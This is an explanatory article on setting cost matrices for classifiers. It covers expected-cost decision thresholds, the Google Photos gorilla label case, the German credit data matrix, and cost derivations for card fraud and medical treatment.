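# Choosing a classifier's confusion cost matrix: setting the values, using human judgement and testing the result

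## What a cost matrix does and why its values are in doubt

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, a diagnostic program sorts photographs of skin lesions by disease, and a photo library labels pictures "dog" or "birthday party". Many classifiers estimate a probability for every class and then use a rule to turn those probabilities into one answer. The rule also needs to account for how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the probabilities do not measure. For example, sending home a patient with an undetected cancer is a worse mistake than removing a harmless mole.

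A cost matrix is a table whose entry c(k,y) is the cost of predicting class k when the true class is y. Rows stand for predictions and columns for true classes, as in Turney's *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, which catalogues the costs that arise when a program learns to classify. Entries for correct predictions are usually zero. Turney allows costs to be measured in dollars, seconds or abstract units of utility. In medicine, the cost may include a patient's quality of life, so far as anyone can measure it.

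A confusion matrix has the same shape as a cost matrix, but it counts how often a classifier predicted k when the truth was y, without recording how serious each error is. Multiplying each count by the matching cost and adding the results gives the total cost of using the classifier. Suppose a missed melanoma costs 100, a false alarm over a mole costs 4, and two classifiers each make ten errors in a thousand cases. Both are 99% accurate, but if the first classifier's errors are all missed melanomas and the second's are all false alarms, those errors cost 1,000 and 40 respectively.

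People who never write down a cost matrix still use one. The default is equal-cost loss, also called 0-1 loss, which assigns 0 to a correct label and 1 to any error. Turney points out that this is the error rate. Anyone who picks the classifier with the highest accuracy has therefore accepted this cost matrix, usually without examining it.

### The expected-cost rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule for acting on a cost matrix. Write p(y|x) for the probability that case x belongs to class y. The expected cost of predicting k is its cost averaged over the possible true classes, weighted by their probabilities:

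expected cost of k = Σ_y p(y|x) · c(k,y)

The best prediction is the class k that makes this sum smallest. Under equal-cost loss, the sum is 1 − p(k|x), the probability that k is wrong, so the best prediction is the most probable class.

Even with well-chosen costs, the rule works only as well as the probabilities that go into it. Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the cases given a 10% chance of melanoma is a melanoma. If a program reports 1% for a group of lesions of which 5% are melanomas, its decisions will be roughly the same as if it had the right probability but every cost in the melanoma column were divided by five.

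Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are, then computing the best decision from its estimated probabilities and the costs. He argues that building the costs into the training data, for instance by changing the proportion of positive and negative examples, has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Keeping the costs separate also lets a hospital or a company revise them later without retraining the classifier.

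With two classes the rule turns into a threshold. Call the classes positive and negative, let p be the probability of positive, and let correct predictions cost nothing. Write FP for the cost of a false positive and FN for the cost of a false negative. Predicting positive has an expected cost of (1 − p) · FP, since it goes wrong only when the case is negative. Predicting negative has an expected cost of p · FN. Positive is the cheaper prediction when

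(1 − p) · FP < p · FN, that is, when p > FP / (FP + FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Dividing through by FP gives 1 / (1 + r), where r = FN/FP is the cost ratio. With equal costs, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and to 1% if a miss is ninety-nine times as bad. If correct predictions also have costs, FP and FN are the extra costs of being wrong rather than right. So in a two-class task the threshold depends only on the cost ratio, and nobody needs to settle the absolute cost of either error.

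### An example with three classes

A third class removes this convenience. For example, a photograph of a skin lesion might show melanoma (M), a dangerous cancer; basal cell carcinoma (B), a common cancer that seldom spreads; or a benign mole (N). Suppose a classifier gives these the probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. All numbers in this example, including the costs, are invented.

| Prediction | True class M (0.05) | True class B (0.15) | True class N (0.80) | Expected cost |
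|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 3 | 3.4 |
| N | 100 | 10 | 0 | 6.5 |

The expected cost in the last row is 0.05 × 100 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.80 × 0 = 6.5, and the other two rows are calculated the same way. Basal cell carcinoma has the lowest expected cost, so the rule selects B, although a benign mole is more than five times as probable. With equal costs, the same photograph and classifier would give expected costs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.20, and the rule would select N.

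The example also shows that some entries matter much more than others. The expected cost of B is only 0.1 lower than that of M, so raising the cost of calling a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma from 20 to 23 would make the rule select M. The cost of calling a melanoma benign, set at 100, could take any value above 38 without changing the choice for this patient; below 38, the rule would select N. With the original costs, a small shift in the probabilities, to 0.06 for melanoma and 0.79 for a mole, also changes the choice from B to M. For a lesion with other probabilities, a different entry might decide the choice, so a designer cannot tell in advance which costs need care and which can safely be guessed.

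### The Google Photos error

The best-known case of a classifier that may have had the wrong costs is Google Photos. Google released the app in May 2015, with software that sorted users' pictures by what they showed. That June, Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, noticed a folder named "gorillas" among his pictures. According to the New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021), it held more than 80 photos of a friend at a concert. The friend was Black, as is Alciné, who was also in the pictures according to other accounts. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. In an interview for WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*, he explained that the label was so bad because people have long used the word to demean Black people.

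Google told the BBC it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", and it stopped the app from labelling anything a gorilla. The block was still in place when reporters tested the app with 40,000 images for Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking all four words. In May 2023 journalists tested it again with 44 images for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The app still found no gorillas, and it also missed baboons and orangutans, which Wired had been able to find five years before. Apple's app had much the same gaps.

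Google has since changed how the search works. In *Ask Photos*, Selier (2024) announced a version built on the company's Gemini models. In March 2026, Google promised a simple switch back to the classic search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). The 2023 result comes from the older system and may not hold for the newer one.

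By removing the gorilla label, Google in effect deleted a row from its cost matrix. A spokesman told the New York Times in 2023 that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who joined after the incident and worked with the Photos team, defended the removal, "at least for a while", with an expected-cost argument that used no numbers. She weighed how often anyone needs a gorilla label against the harm of a wrong one.

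The argument does not depend on exact costs. Let b be the cost of leaving a real gorilla unlabelled and C the cost of putting the label on a person. Under the threshold rule, the app should show the label only if the probability that the picture shows a person is below b / (b + C). If C is a million times b, that probability must be below about one in a million. Checking that a classifier's probabilities are right at that level would take millions of test pictures, and Wired reported that the app had 500 million users, enough for very rare errors to turn up somewhere. A company that accepts such a C therefore has good reason to drop the label altogether, while one that thinks C is only a thousand times b should keep the label and show it on clear pictures.

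Google responded less drastically to errors with another label, "gun". *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* (Kayser-Bril) describes a 2020 test in which Google's image service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", but labelled the same hand "tool" when it had a light overlay. Google apologised and kept the label, but now shows it only when the software is highly certain. Raising the threshold for "gun" amounts to setting a higher cost for applying it wrongly.

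### Russell's diagnosis and its rival

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) blames the costs assigned to errors. He distinguishes two roles for a trained network. In a perceptual role, it passes probabilities, say 70% for a Norfolk terrier and 30% for a Norwich terrier, to the rest of the system, which decides what to do with them. The network then only needs to be as accurate and well calibrated as possible. In the other role, its output is itself an action with consequences, such as posting a label on someone's photo. Unless every label is sure to be right, the designer has to specify the cost of mistaking an object of type A for one of type B. Russell considers it "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimised a fixed loss with the same cost for every error, in which case calling a person a gorilla would have counted the same as confusing the two terriers.

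Russell acknowledges that this is an inference, writing that exactly how the error occurred is unclear. The label, the apology and the block are on record, but he reconstructed the loss function from how designers ordinarily build such systems. His reconstruction is reasonable and does not depend much on the details of training. Software that shows the most probable label, or every label above one common cut-off, treats all errors alike at the moment of decision, whatever loss its designers trained it with.

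Russell does not think Google could have just written the right matrix, because thousands of possible labels give millions of potentially distinct costs. He proposes that the system treat the costs as uncertain, occasionally ask its designers which of two errors is worse, and decline to label some images. Turney's catalogue already allowed for much of this, since it includes a probability distribution over each cost and an extra row for the answer "unknown". Google's block is cruder than Russell's plan, under which a system could decide for each picture whether to label it. Russell reports that by 2018 the app would not name the animal in a very clear picture of a gorilla with two babies.

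In one of his sample questions, the system asks whether it is worse to mistake a dog for a cat or a person for an animal. Such a question would be hard to ask well, because mistaking a person for an animal does more harm in some cases than in others. Yonatan Zunger, the Google executive who replied to Alciné, said that the app had earlier tagged people of all races as dogs "for similar reasons", NDTV reported. A dog label on a white person's photo is silly or mildly insulting, while a gorilla label on a Black person's photo repeats a slur. A matrix with one row for "animal" and one column for "person" gives both errors the same cost. Turney suggests splitting a class when costs vary within it, but here that would make the matrix even larger and have the software sort people by skin colour.

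The rival explanation is that the network had learned badly. Two former Google employees who worked on the technology told the New York Times in 2023 that the training collection held too few photos of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Eighty misfiled photos of one friend look more like a failure to recognise him than bad luck on close calls, though photos from a single concert resemble each other and may all have failed for one reason. Kayser-Bril lists several possible causes of such errors, including unbalanced data and racist tagging by labellers, and concludes that nobody can identify the cause without an independent audit.

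Zunger's list of repairs covers both explanations. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) quotes him on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on "better recognition of dark-skinned faces". Being careful about certain words changes the costs, even if he did not call it that, and better recognition changes the probabilities.

Better training data would have made the network less likely to classify a person as a gorilla, but any remaining errors would still have counted no more than confusing two breeds of terrier. More data can also make other errors worse. Mozilla Foundation's *Scaling generative AI datasets disproportionately scales racist outputs* describes image models whose training sets grew from 400 million to 2 billion samples. The larger sets made the models less likely to mistake Black faces for apes or other animals, but in the larger models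 the probability of predicting "criminal" rose by 65% for an image of a Black man and by 69% for one of a Latino man.

Better costs would have kept the worst labels off the screen without making the network any better at recognising people. Suppose that calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000 and the opposite error costs 1. If the network gives "gorilla" a probability of 99%, showing that label has an expected cost of 10, against 0.99 for "person", so the label should not be shown. At 99.99% it should be, and a network trained on too few Black faces may well give a photo of a person that probability. A cost matrix protects against errors only when the probabilities reflect the doubt, so Google needed both better costs and a better network, whichever explanation is closer to the truth.

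Repairing the data is familiar work, and its success can be measured by counting errors. There is no such check for the costs. The 1,000 in the last paragraph and the 100 for a missed melanoma are both invented, and Google's public defence of its block gives no figure, only the judgement that one harm outweighs one benefit. Anyone who has to fill in a cost matrix must therefore ask where the numbers can come from, and whether people's sense that one error is worse than another is steady and precise enough to supply them.

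## Settling what each entry measures

If a hospital asks a dermatologist how bad it is to call a melanoma a benign mole, her answer will depend on what happens to the patient next. The error may kill a patient who never hears from the clinic again, but it is much less serious if he comes back for a second photograph in three months. She also needs to know whether to count the clinic's expenses or only the patient's health, how many years ahead to look, and what to compare the harm with. Two doctors who settle these points differently will give different numbers even if they agree on all the medical facts.

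### Costs belong to actions

A wrong label usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. Elkan treats a prediction as a decision to act as if the predicted class were the true one, and *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) recommends working out costs from the action that follows each outcome. In one of its examples, a company tries to predict which customers are about to leave and makes each of them a retention offer that costs M. Missing a customer who is leaving costs the company that customer's revenue R times the chance that an offer would have worked, which the paper puts at 25%.

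| Prediction and action | Customer is leaving | Customer is staying |
|---|---|---|
| "Leaving": make the offer | M | M |
| "Staying": do nothing | 0.25 × R | 0 |

Both costs in the top row are the same because the company pays for the offer whether or not the customer was going to leave. If M is 10 and R is 100, the offer is worth making when 25p > 10, which means when p, the probability of leaving, is above 40%. A cheaper offer, or one that works more often, would change the matrix even if the classifier and its errors stayed the same.

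Two labels that lead to the same action should therefore have identical rows. In the lesion example above, the entry for calling a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma was 20. If the clinic removes both cancers in the same week by the same operation, that entry should be 0, like the entry for a correctly labelled melanoma. The 20 makes sense only if the clinic treats the two differently, for instance by giving basal cell carcinomas a later appointment. However, "the same action" must include everything that happens because of the label. A patient who hears "melanoma" may be much more distressed than one who hears "basal cell carcinoma", even if both have the same operation. In Google Photos, showing the word was itself the harmful act.

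### Whose losses, how long and in what unit

The two errors in a matrix often hurt different people. Lombardo and colleagues mention auditors who judge whether a company will go bankrupt. An auditor who passes a company that then fails may be liable to its creditors and shareholders. If the auditor wrongly expects a sound company to fail, that company may lose access to credit. They cite two estimates of the cost ratio between these errors, one of about 35 and the other between 10 and 50. If an auditor left out the sound company's losses, the second error would seem almost harmless and the ratio would be higher.

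The period over which effects are counted can also matter. A biopsy leaves a scar within weeks, while an untreated melanoma may take years to kill, so a matrix that covered only the first month would wrongly rate an unnecessary biopsy as worse than a missed melanoma. Elkan counts the possible prevention of further fraud as a benefit of refusing a fraudulent card payment, which makes sense only if the matrix includes effects beyond that one payment.

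The entries can be in any unit, but they must all use the same one. A clinic that measures operations in dollars and missed cancers in years of life has to choose an exchange rate between the two before it can calculate an expected cost. That rate is a judgement about what a year of life is worth, so measuring the dollars and years more carefully will not determine it.

### Elkan's conditions

Elkan gives some checks that expose a bad matrix before anyone argues about the size of its entries. The first is that an error should cost more than the correct label for the same true class, so c(k,y) > c(y,y) whenever k differs from y. He states this for two classes, and O'Brien, Gupta and Gray (2008), in *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates*, assume it for any number. If a false positive cost no more than a correct negative, while a false negative still cost more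 than a correct positive, predicting "positive" would never cost more than predicting "negative", whichever class was true, and the rule would label every case positive.

Accurate costs can break this condition. Suppose the retention offer costs 30 instead of 10. For a customer who is leaving, the correct label now costs 30 and the wrong one 25. The figures are right, but the company should not be making the offer. (Lombardo and colleagues set the extra cost of the error to zero for such customers.) A violation can therefore mean either that a number is wrong or that the company chose a bad action for that label. Two labels with identical rows also break the condition, because the error then costs as much as the correct label. Merging the two rows solves this, and the condition then compares the right action for a class with the wrong ones.

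Elkan's other check compares whole rows. If every entry in row k is at least as high as the entry in the same column of row m, then no weighting of the columns can give k a lower average cost, so the rule never needs to choose k. Elkan says that row k "dominates" row m, which is confusing because k is the row that isn't needed. A row can pass this check and still go unused. Suppose either error in a two-class task costs 1, and referring a case to a person costs 0.6. Referral costs less than an error, so neither label has a lower cost than referral in every column. But the better of the two labels never has an expected cost above 0.5, so the system never refers a case.

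### Changes that leave every decision the same

Many matrices that look different lead to the same decisions. Multiply every entry by a positive number a, and the expected cost of predicting k becomes

Σ_y p(y|x) · a · c(k,y) = a · Σ_y p(y|x) · c(k,y).

Multiplying every entry in the cost matrix by the same positive number scales every prediction's expected cost equally, so the prediction with the lowest expected cost doesn't change. A bank can therefore measure costs in euros or in cents. O'Brien and colleagues state this for any number a, but a must be positive, because a negative a would give the worst prediction the lowest expected cost.

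Now add a constant b to every entry in the column for one true class, z. The expected cost of predicting k becomes

Σ_y p(y|x) · c(k,y) + p(z|x) · b.

The added term does not contain k, so it raises the expected cost of every prediction by the same amount, and the prediction with the lowest expected cost again stays the same. A constant added to a column applies whenever the true class is z, whatever the classifier predicts. A constant added to a row raises the expected cost of only one prediction, so it can change which prediction has the lowest expected cost.

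These two results show how many numbers a designer has to supply. A matrix for K classes has K² entries. Subtracting each column's diagonal entry from the whole column sets the cost of every correct prediction to 0, which removes K of them. Dividing everything by one of the remaining costs turns that one into 1 and removes another. That leaves

K² − K − 1

free numbers: 1 for two classes, 5 for three and 89 for ten. Elkan counted two for a two-class matrix, because he shifted all four entries by a single constant. He noticed that the threshold needs only one number and put the mismatch down to the decision rule being nonlinear, but shifting each column separately gives one straight away.

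Listing the actions first can reduce how many numbers have to be set. With A actions and K classes, the same steps leave AK − K − 1 numbers. A clinic that distinguishes ten skin diseases but has only three possible actions (operate this week, make an appointment, send the patient home) needs 19 numbers instead of the 89 in a full ten-class matrix. Adding a row for "refer to a specialist" to the full matrix raises its count to 99.

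The matrix can't be rescaled freely when its values have to be compared with a price outside it. Turney points out that deciding whether a medical test is worth paying for requires knowing what errors cost. Suppose a blood test costs $50 and a clinic knows only that a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm. The clinic can choose between labels, but it cannot decide whether to order the test.

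### The German credit matrix

The best-known argument about baselines concerns a thousand loans that a German bank made between 1973 and 1975. Researchers have used them to compare classifiers since the 1990s, and the data come with a cost matrix:

| Prediction and action | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad payer": deny the loan | 0 | 1 |
| "Good payer": approve it | 5 | 0 |

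*Statlog (German Credit Data)*, the UCI Machine Learning Repository page that distributes the data, gives only one reason for its costs, which is that calling a bad customer good is worse than the reverse. That supports making the first cost higher, but not making it five times the second. The page puts the true classes in the rows of the matrix. Anyone who took the rows for predictions would swap the 1 and the 5, and would approve applicants with a default probability of up to 5/6 instead of 1/6.

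Elkan objects that the matrix is incoherent. When the bank denies a loan, no money moves, whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both entries in the "deny" row should be the same. The matrix has a 1 there because someone counted the lost profit on a good payer as a cost. Counting lost profit is legitimate, but only against a fixed baseline, and here the baseline shifts. In the "default" column, 0 means that the bank's assets stay as they were, while in the "repay" column it means that the bank has earned its profit of 1. Elkan prefers to record benefits, measured from the bank's position before it decides, because this mistake is then harder to make. With his figures, and with gains as negative costs, a coherent matrix is:

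| Prediction and action | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad payer": deny the loan | 0 | 0 |
| "Good payer": approve it | 5 | −1 |

Adding 1 to the "repay" column of this matrix produces the original one, so by the result on columns, the two must lead to the same decision for every applicant. If p is the probability of default, a bank using the coherent matrix approves an applicant when 5p − (1 − p) < 0, and a bank using the original approves when 5p < 1 − p. Both conditions simplify to p < 1/6, so a bank would lose nothing by using the "erroneous" matrix to decide on applications.

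The original matrix gives misleading totals when the applicants differ. Elkan imagines a bank with one customer in each of the four cells. It loses 5 on one loan and earns 1 on another, so its assets change by −4. A second bank lends to four people who all repay, and gains 4. The banks' results differ by 8, but the original matrix assigns them costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. This is because it adds 1 for every good payer who applies, whatever the bank decides, and the first bank has two good payers while the second has four. The error can be much larger. Suppose two branches each turn away all of their hundred applicants. Both earn nothing, but if 90 of the applicants at one branch and 50 at the other would have repaid, the original matrix assigns the branches costs of 90 and 50. Comparing two classifiers on the same applicants is safe, because the matrix adds the same amount to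 both totals.

Elkan is right about the baseline, but the sizes of the costs matter much more to anyone deciding on loans. The tutorial *Cost-Sensitive Classification* uses a single baseline in its matrix for these loans, with a gain of 0.35 on a good loan and a loss of 1 on a bad one. It would approve applicants with a probability of default below 26%. *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU in Munich, has a cost ratio of 3, which puts the cut-off at 25%. Knoll, Nakhaeizadeh and Tausend, in *Cost-Sensitive Pruning of Decision Trees*, used a ratio of 13.29, which they say came from the users of the data. That ratio puts the cut-off at 7%. Correcting the baseline would not change any of these cut-offs.

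A mixed baseline changes decisions when two entries share a consequence but only one includes it. Lombardo and colleagues follow *Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Logistic Regression for Credit Scoring* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten, 2014) in assuming that a bank lends a refused applicant's money to somebody else. They include the expected result of that second loan in the cost of refusing a good payer, but leave the cost of refusing a bad payer at 0, although the bank has the money to lend in both cases.

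Suppose one applicant in ten defaults in the German example. The second loan then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. Under their scheme, refusing a good payer costs 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the bank approves anyone whose probability of default is below 0.6/5.6, or 10.7%. But a bank that can always lend to an average applicant should approve only applicants who are safer than average, so the threshold should be 10%. Entering −0.4 in both cells of the "deny" row of the coherent matrix gives this threshold. The error is small here, but adding constants to columns cannot remove it.

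### Weights that only offset rare classes

Some matrices contain numbers that do not measure harm. SLDS LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning* describes a common heuristic that bases the costs on class sizes. It sets the cost of mistaking a rare class for a common one to the number of common cases divided by the number of rare ones, and the cost of the opposite mistake to 1. With two classes, the decision threshold then equals the share of the rare class, so the rule flags every case that is more likely than average to belong to it. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, the cost ratio is 99, however serious or mild the disease is.

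Such weights also depend on how the data were collected. The German file has 700 good payers and 300 bad ones, which gives a ratio of 2.3. But according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the sample heavily over-represents bad payers. If 5% of the bank's borrowers defaulted, a representative sample would give a ratio of 19, even though each default would cost the bank the same amount.

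The heuristic often ranks the two errors correctly, since missing the rare class is often the worse one. Lombardo and colleagues derive when it is exactly right: training or choosing a classifier for accuracy on artificially balanced classes minimises total cost only if the true cost ratio equals the number of negative cases divided by the number of positive ones. In their simulations with customer and credit data, measures designed to correct for rare classes tracked total cost well only near that ratio, and plain accuracy did better than many of them when errors on the common class were costlier.

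Class shares do affect decisions, but they belong in the probabilities. Elkan proves a formula for moving a probability from one population to another, provided that good payers look alike in both and so do bad payers. It is simplest in odds, meaning p / (1 − p):

odds in the real population = odds in the sample × (real odds of the class ÷ sample odds of the class).

This may explain why Knoll and colleagues' decision trees refused almost every applicant when they used a ratio of 13.29. They took the result as a sign of how much depends on a precise matrix, but the cause may have been the sample rather than the ratio. In a sample where 30% of borrowers default, few applicants can have a risk below the 7% cutoff the ratio implies. If the real default rate were 5%, a real risk of 7% would correspond to 38% in the sample, and the same matrix would let many more people through.

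### When one number per pair is too coarse

A cost is often case-dependent, meaning it varies with the individual case as well as the pair of classes, as the harm of an animal label in Google Photos does. Turney's examples include fraud, where missing a larger sum costs more, and medicine, where a wrong diagnosis may do more harm to an elderly patient.

*Learning Linear Classifiers Sensitive to Example Dependent and Noisy Costs* (Geibel, Brefeld and Wysotzki, 2003) gives each of the German loans its own costs. It assumes that refusing a good payer loses 10% annual interest on the amount over the loan's term, and that approving a bad payer loses 75% of the amount. With amounts rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the average loss is 6.27 for refusing a good payer and 29.51 for approving a bad one, a ratio of 4.7, which is close to the official 5. This only weakly supports the official figure, because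 the interest rate and the 75% are guesses and, according to the repository, the amounts in the file come from an unknown transformation.

On these assumptions, the cost ratio for a loan of d months is 0.75 ÷ (0.1 × d/12), or 90/d. For a one-year loan the ratio is 7.5, and the bank should approve if the probability of default is below 12%. For a four-year loan it is 1.9, and the cut-off rises to 35%. A matrix made from the two averages sets a cut-off of 17.5% for every loan. The bank would then approve a one-year loan with a 15% risk of default, although the expected loss is 11.3% of the amount and the expected interest only 8.5%. It would also refuse a four-year loan with a 30% risk, although the expected interest (28%) exceeds the expected loss (22.5%).

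The size of the loan does not appear in the ratio because it multiplies all of an applicant's costs equally, and multiplying a matrix by a positive number changes no decision. So for choosing a label, one number per pair is enough unless something known at the time of the decision, such as the length of the loan, changes the cost of one error relative to another. In that case, the entry can be a formula. For anything the bank cannot know yet, such as how much a particular defaulter will repay, it can use an average over similar cases, as Geibel and colleagues do for noisy costs.

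They also showed the difference on artificial data with two overlapping groups of points. From left to right, the cost of an error rose for one group and fell for the other. Using a cost matrix could only shift the border towards one group or the other, while using each point's own cost tilted it.

The size of individual costs matters when they are added up. Lombardo and colleagues simulated groups of 200 customers whose costs varied widely and found that average costs still mostly ranked sets of predictions correctly. The ranking became unreliable when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in 60% or more of the revenue. This result is probably too optimistic, because the simulation placed errors at random, so expensive and cheap mistakes tended to balance out. A real classifier may do worst on the expensive cases, for instance if careful fraudsters go after the largest sums.

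Some error costs cannot be calculated one case at a time, even with a formula, because they depend on how the classifier handles the other cases. Turney mentions someone who searches for documents on a topic and would be happy with just one. Missing a relevant document has no cost for this person if the search finds another, but a high cost if it does not.

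## Deriving costs from measured consequences

Once a designer has settled what the entries of a cost matrix measure, she can try to fill them in by following each label into the world. For each pair (k,y), she works out what people will do when they read label k, lists the ways things can then go if the true class is y, and gives each outcome a probability and a loss. The entry is the average loss:

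c(k,y) = Σ_o P(o | k,y) · L(o)

Here o is an outcome, P(o | k,y) is its probability given the label k and the truth y, and L(o) is the loss it causes.

The idea is much older than machine learning. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, credit the philosopher Charles Peirce with an early version from 1884, which set the profit from correct tornado forecasts against the loss from false ones. They also price one branch of a colonoscopy. The instrument perforates the bowel in 0.04% of patients, and 7.5% of those patients die. For somebody with 15 years left to live, the expected loss is 0.0004 × 0.075 × 15 = 0.00045 years, or about four hours. (The paper prints 0.0006.)

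Sometimes two measurements are enough to set the cost matrix. One is the cost C of acting, provided it is the same for positive and negative cases, as with the retention offer above. The other is the loss L from failing to act on a positive case. Acting then has the lower expected cost when p, the probability that the case is positive, exceeds C/L. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) credits this matrix to Ångström, who published it in 1922.

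### Card fraud

Elkan illustrates the method with a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment of x dollars. He records gains instead of costs:

| Action | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 20 | −20 |
| Approve | −x | 0.02x |

If the bank approves a fraudulent payment, it loses the whole amount because it is liable. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys a customer, while refusing a fraudulent one may prevent further theft and lead to an arrest. Elkan does not explain the 2%, which is presumably the bank's fee.

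Let p be the probability of fraud. Refusing gains 20p − 20(1 − p) on average, and approving gains 0.02x(1 − p) − xp. The bank should approve when the second amount is larger, which simplifies to

p < (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The size of the payment affects the decision here, unlike the size of a German loan, because the two $20 entries stay the same as the payment grows. The bank should tolerate up to a 40% chance of fraud on a $10 payment but only up to 4% on a $1,000 payment.

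Elkan gives a reason for each $20 but no data. A bank could measure the cost of annoyance by comparing how often customers close their accounts after a refused payment with how often similar customers do so after an approved one, since some would leave anyway. If refusals drive away one customer in fifty and an account is worth $1,000 to the bank, a wrong refusal costs $20. At one customer in ten, it costs $100. The table gives the highest acceptable probability of fraud under Elkan's figures and under two changes to them.

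| Payment | Elkan's figures | Refusing a fraud gains nothing | Refusing a customer costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | 67% | 77% |
| $100 | 15% | 18% | 46% |
| $1,000 | 4% | 4% | 11% |

The bank can therefore use a rough guess for the value of catching a thief when payments are large, but it needs to find out how many customers it drives away.

### The treatment threshold in medicine

In 1975 the physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their answer. Let B, the benefit, be how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it, and let H, the harm, be how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. The lost benefit is the cost of a false negative and the harm is the cost of a false positive, so by the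 two-class rule the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

H / (H + B).

Health economists often measure both in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year in poor health counts as something in between. Böttcher and Felder add money. If treatment gains a sick patient g QALYs, loses a healthy one h QALYs and costs c dollars, and a QALY is worth v dollars, then B = vg − c and H = vh + c. The threshold becomes

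h / (g + h) + c / (v · (g + h)).

The first term is the threshold a doctor would use if money did not matter, and the second is what the price of treatment adds.

In their example of colorectal cancer, treatment gains 1.5 QALYs and costs $75,000, and a QALY is worth $100,000. They give no figure for the health lost through needless treatment. If none is lost, the first term is 0 and the threshold is 50%, due entirely to the cost of treatment. At $200,000 per QALY, the threshold falls to 25%. At $50,000 it reaches 100%, because treatment then only breaks even for a patient who certainly has cancer. If needless treatment lost 0.2 QALYs (an invented figure), the threshold would be 12% counting health alone and 56% counting the cost of treatment as well, at $100,000 per QALY.

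Even a published benefit may not come from tracing consequences. For coronary artery disease, Böttcher and Felder take a treatment cost of $55,000 from earlier research and set the benefit at $105,000, which puts the treatment threshold at about 34%. They chose that benefit so that their model would recommend the simplest test once the probability of disease reaches 15%, as a European guideline does. *PRICE*, a framework for diagnosing rare diseases, bases its values on general principles in the literature, assigning about 1 to a correct diagnosis and less than 0 to a missed one. If 0 means dead, as it usually does for QALYs, this rates every missed diagnosis as worse than death.

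Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. The chance of a clot then enters both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving it untreated. To avoid this, they treat the patient's predisposition as certain and compare risks directly. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, it is worth taking when the risk of a clot without it exceeds 0.02 / 0.8 = 2.5%. They also multiply the harm by a weight for the patient's values. Someone who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot should take the drug only if their risk of a clot without it exceeds 5%.

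### Two diagnostic systems

*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) applies this kind of accounting to a program that checks pulse recordings from wearable devices for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. A false alarm leads to a $614 test and a $76 visit to a doctor, so it costs $690. A missed case carries a 2.5% risk of stroke within a year, and treating a stroke costs $44,929, so a miss costs 0.025 × $44,929 = $1,123. The threshold is 690 / (690 + 1,123), or 38%. For patients with a 5.5% risk of stroke, the threshold is 22%.

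For a program that predicted strokes instead of atrial fibrillation, a miss should cost the full $44,929, because the program's probabilities would already include the risk of stroke. Multiplying this by 2.5% would count that risk twice, the error that Djulbegovic and colleagues describe, and make the cost of a miss forty times too low.

A correct detection also has costs. It leads to the same test and visit, plus $2,212 for blood-thinning drugs, $76 for a follow-up and an expected $1,138 for treating bleeding caused by the drugs. The total is $4,116, far more than the $1,123 for a miss, so on these figures the cheapest policy is never to detect anyone. Bench instead enters 0 for a correct detection, to study the net consequences of wrong decisions. This changes only one entry in the column, so it isn't one of the harmless adjustments described earlier. Subtracting $4,116 from both entries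 would give a miss a cost of −$2,993. The 38% threshold therefore depends on that zero as much as on the traced costs.

The calculation omits the patient's loss, since $44,929 is only the bill for treating a stroke. If the drugs prevented every stroke, a year of treatment would pay for itself once avoiding a stroke was worth about $165,000. Subtracting the bill leaves about $120,000 for the patient's loss, or 1.2 QALYs at $100,000 each. Bench calls the model a toy and also notes that a wearable device records repeatedly, so it may catch in the next recording what it missed in the last one. Assigning a year's risk of stroke to every missed recording therefore overstates the cost.

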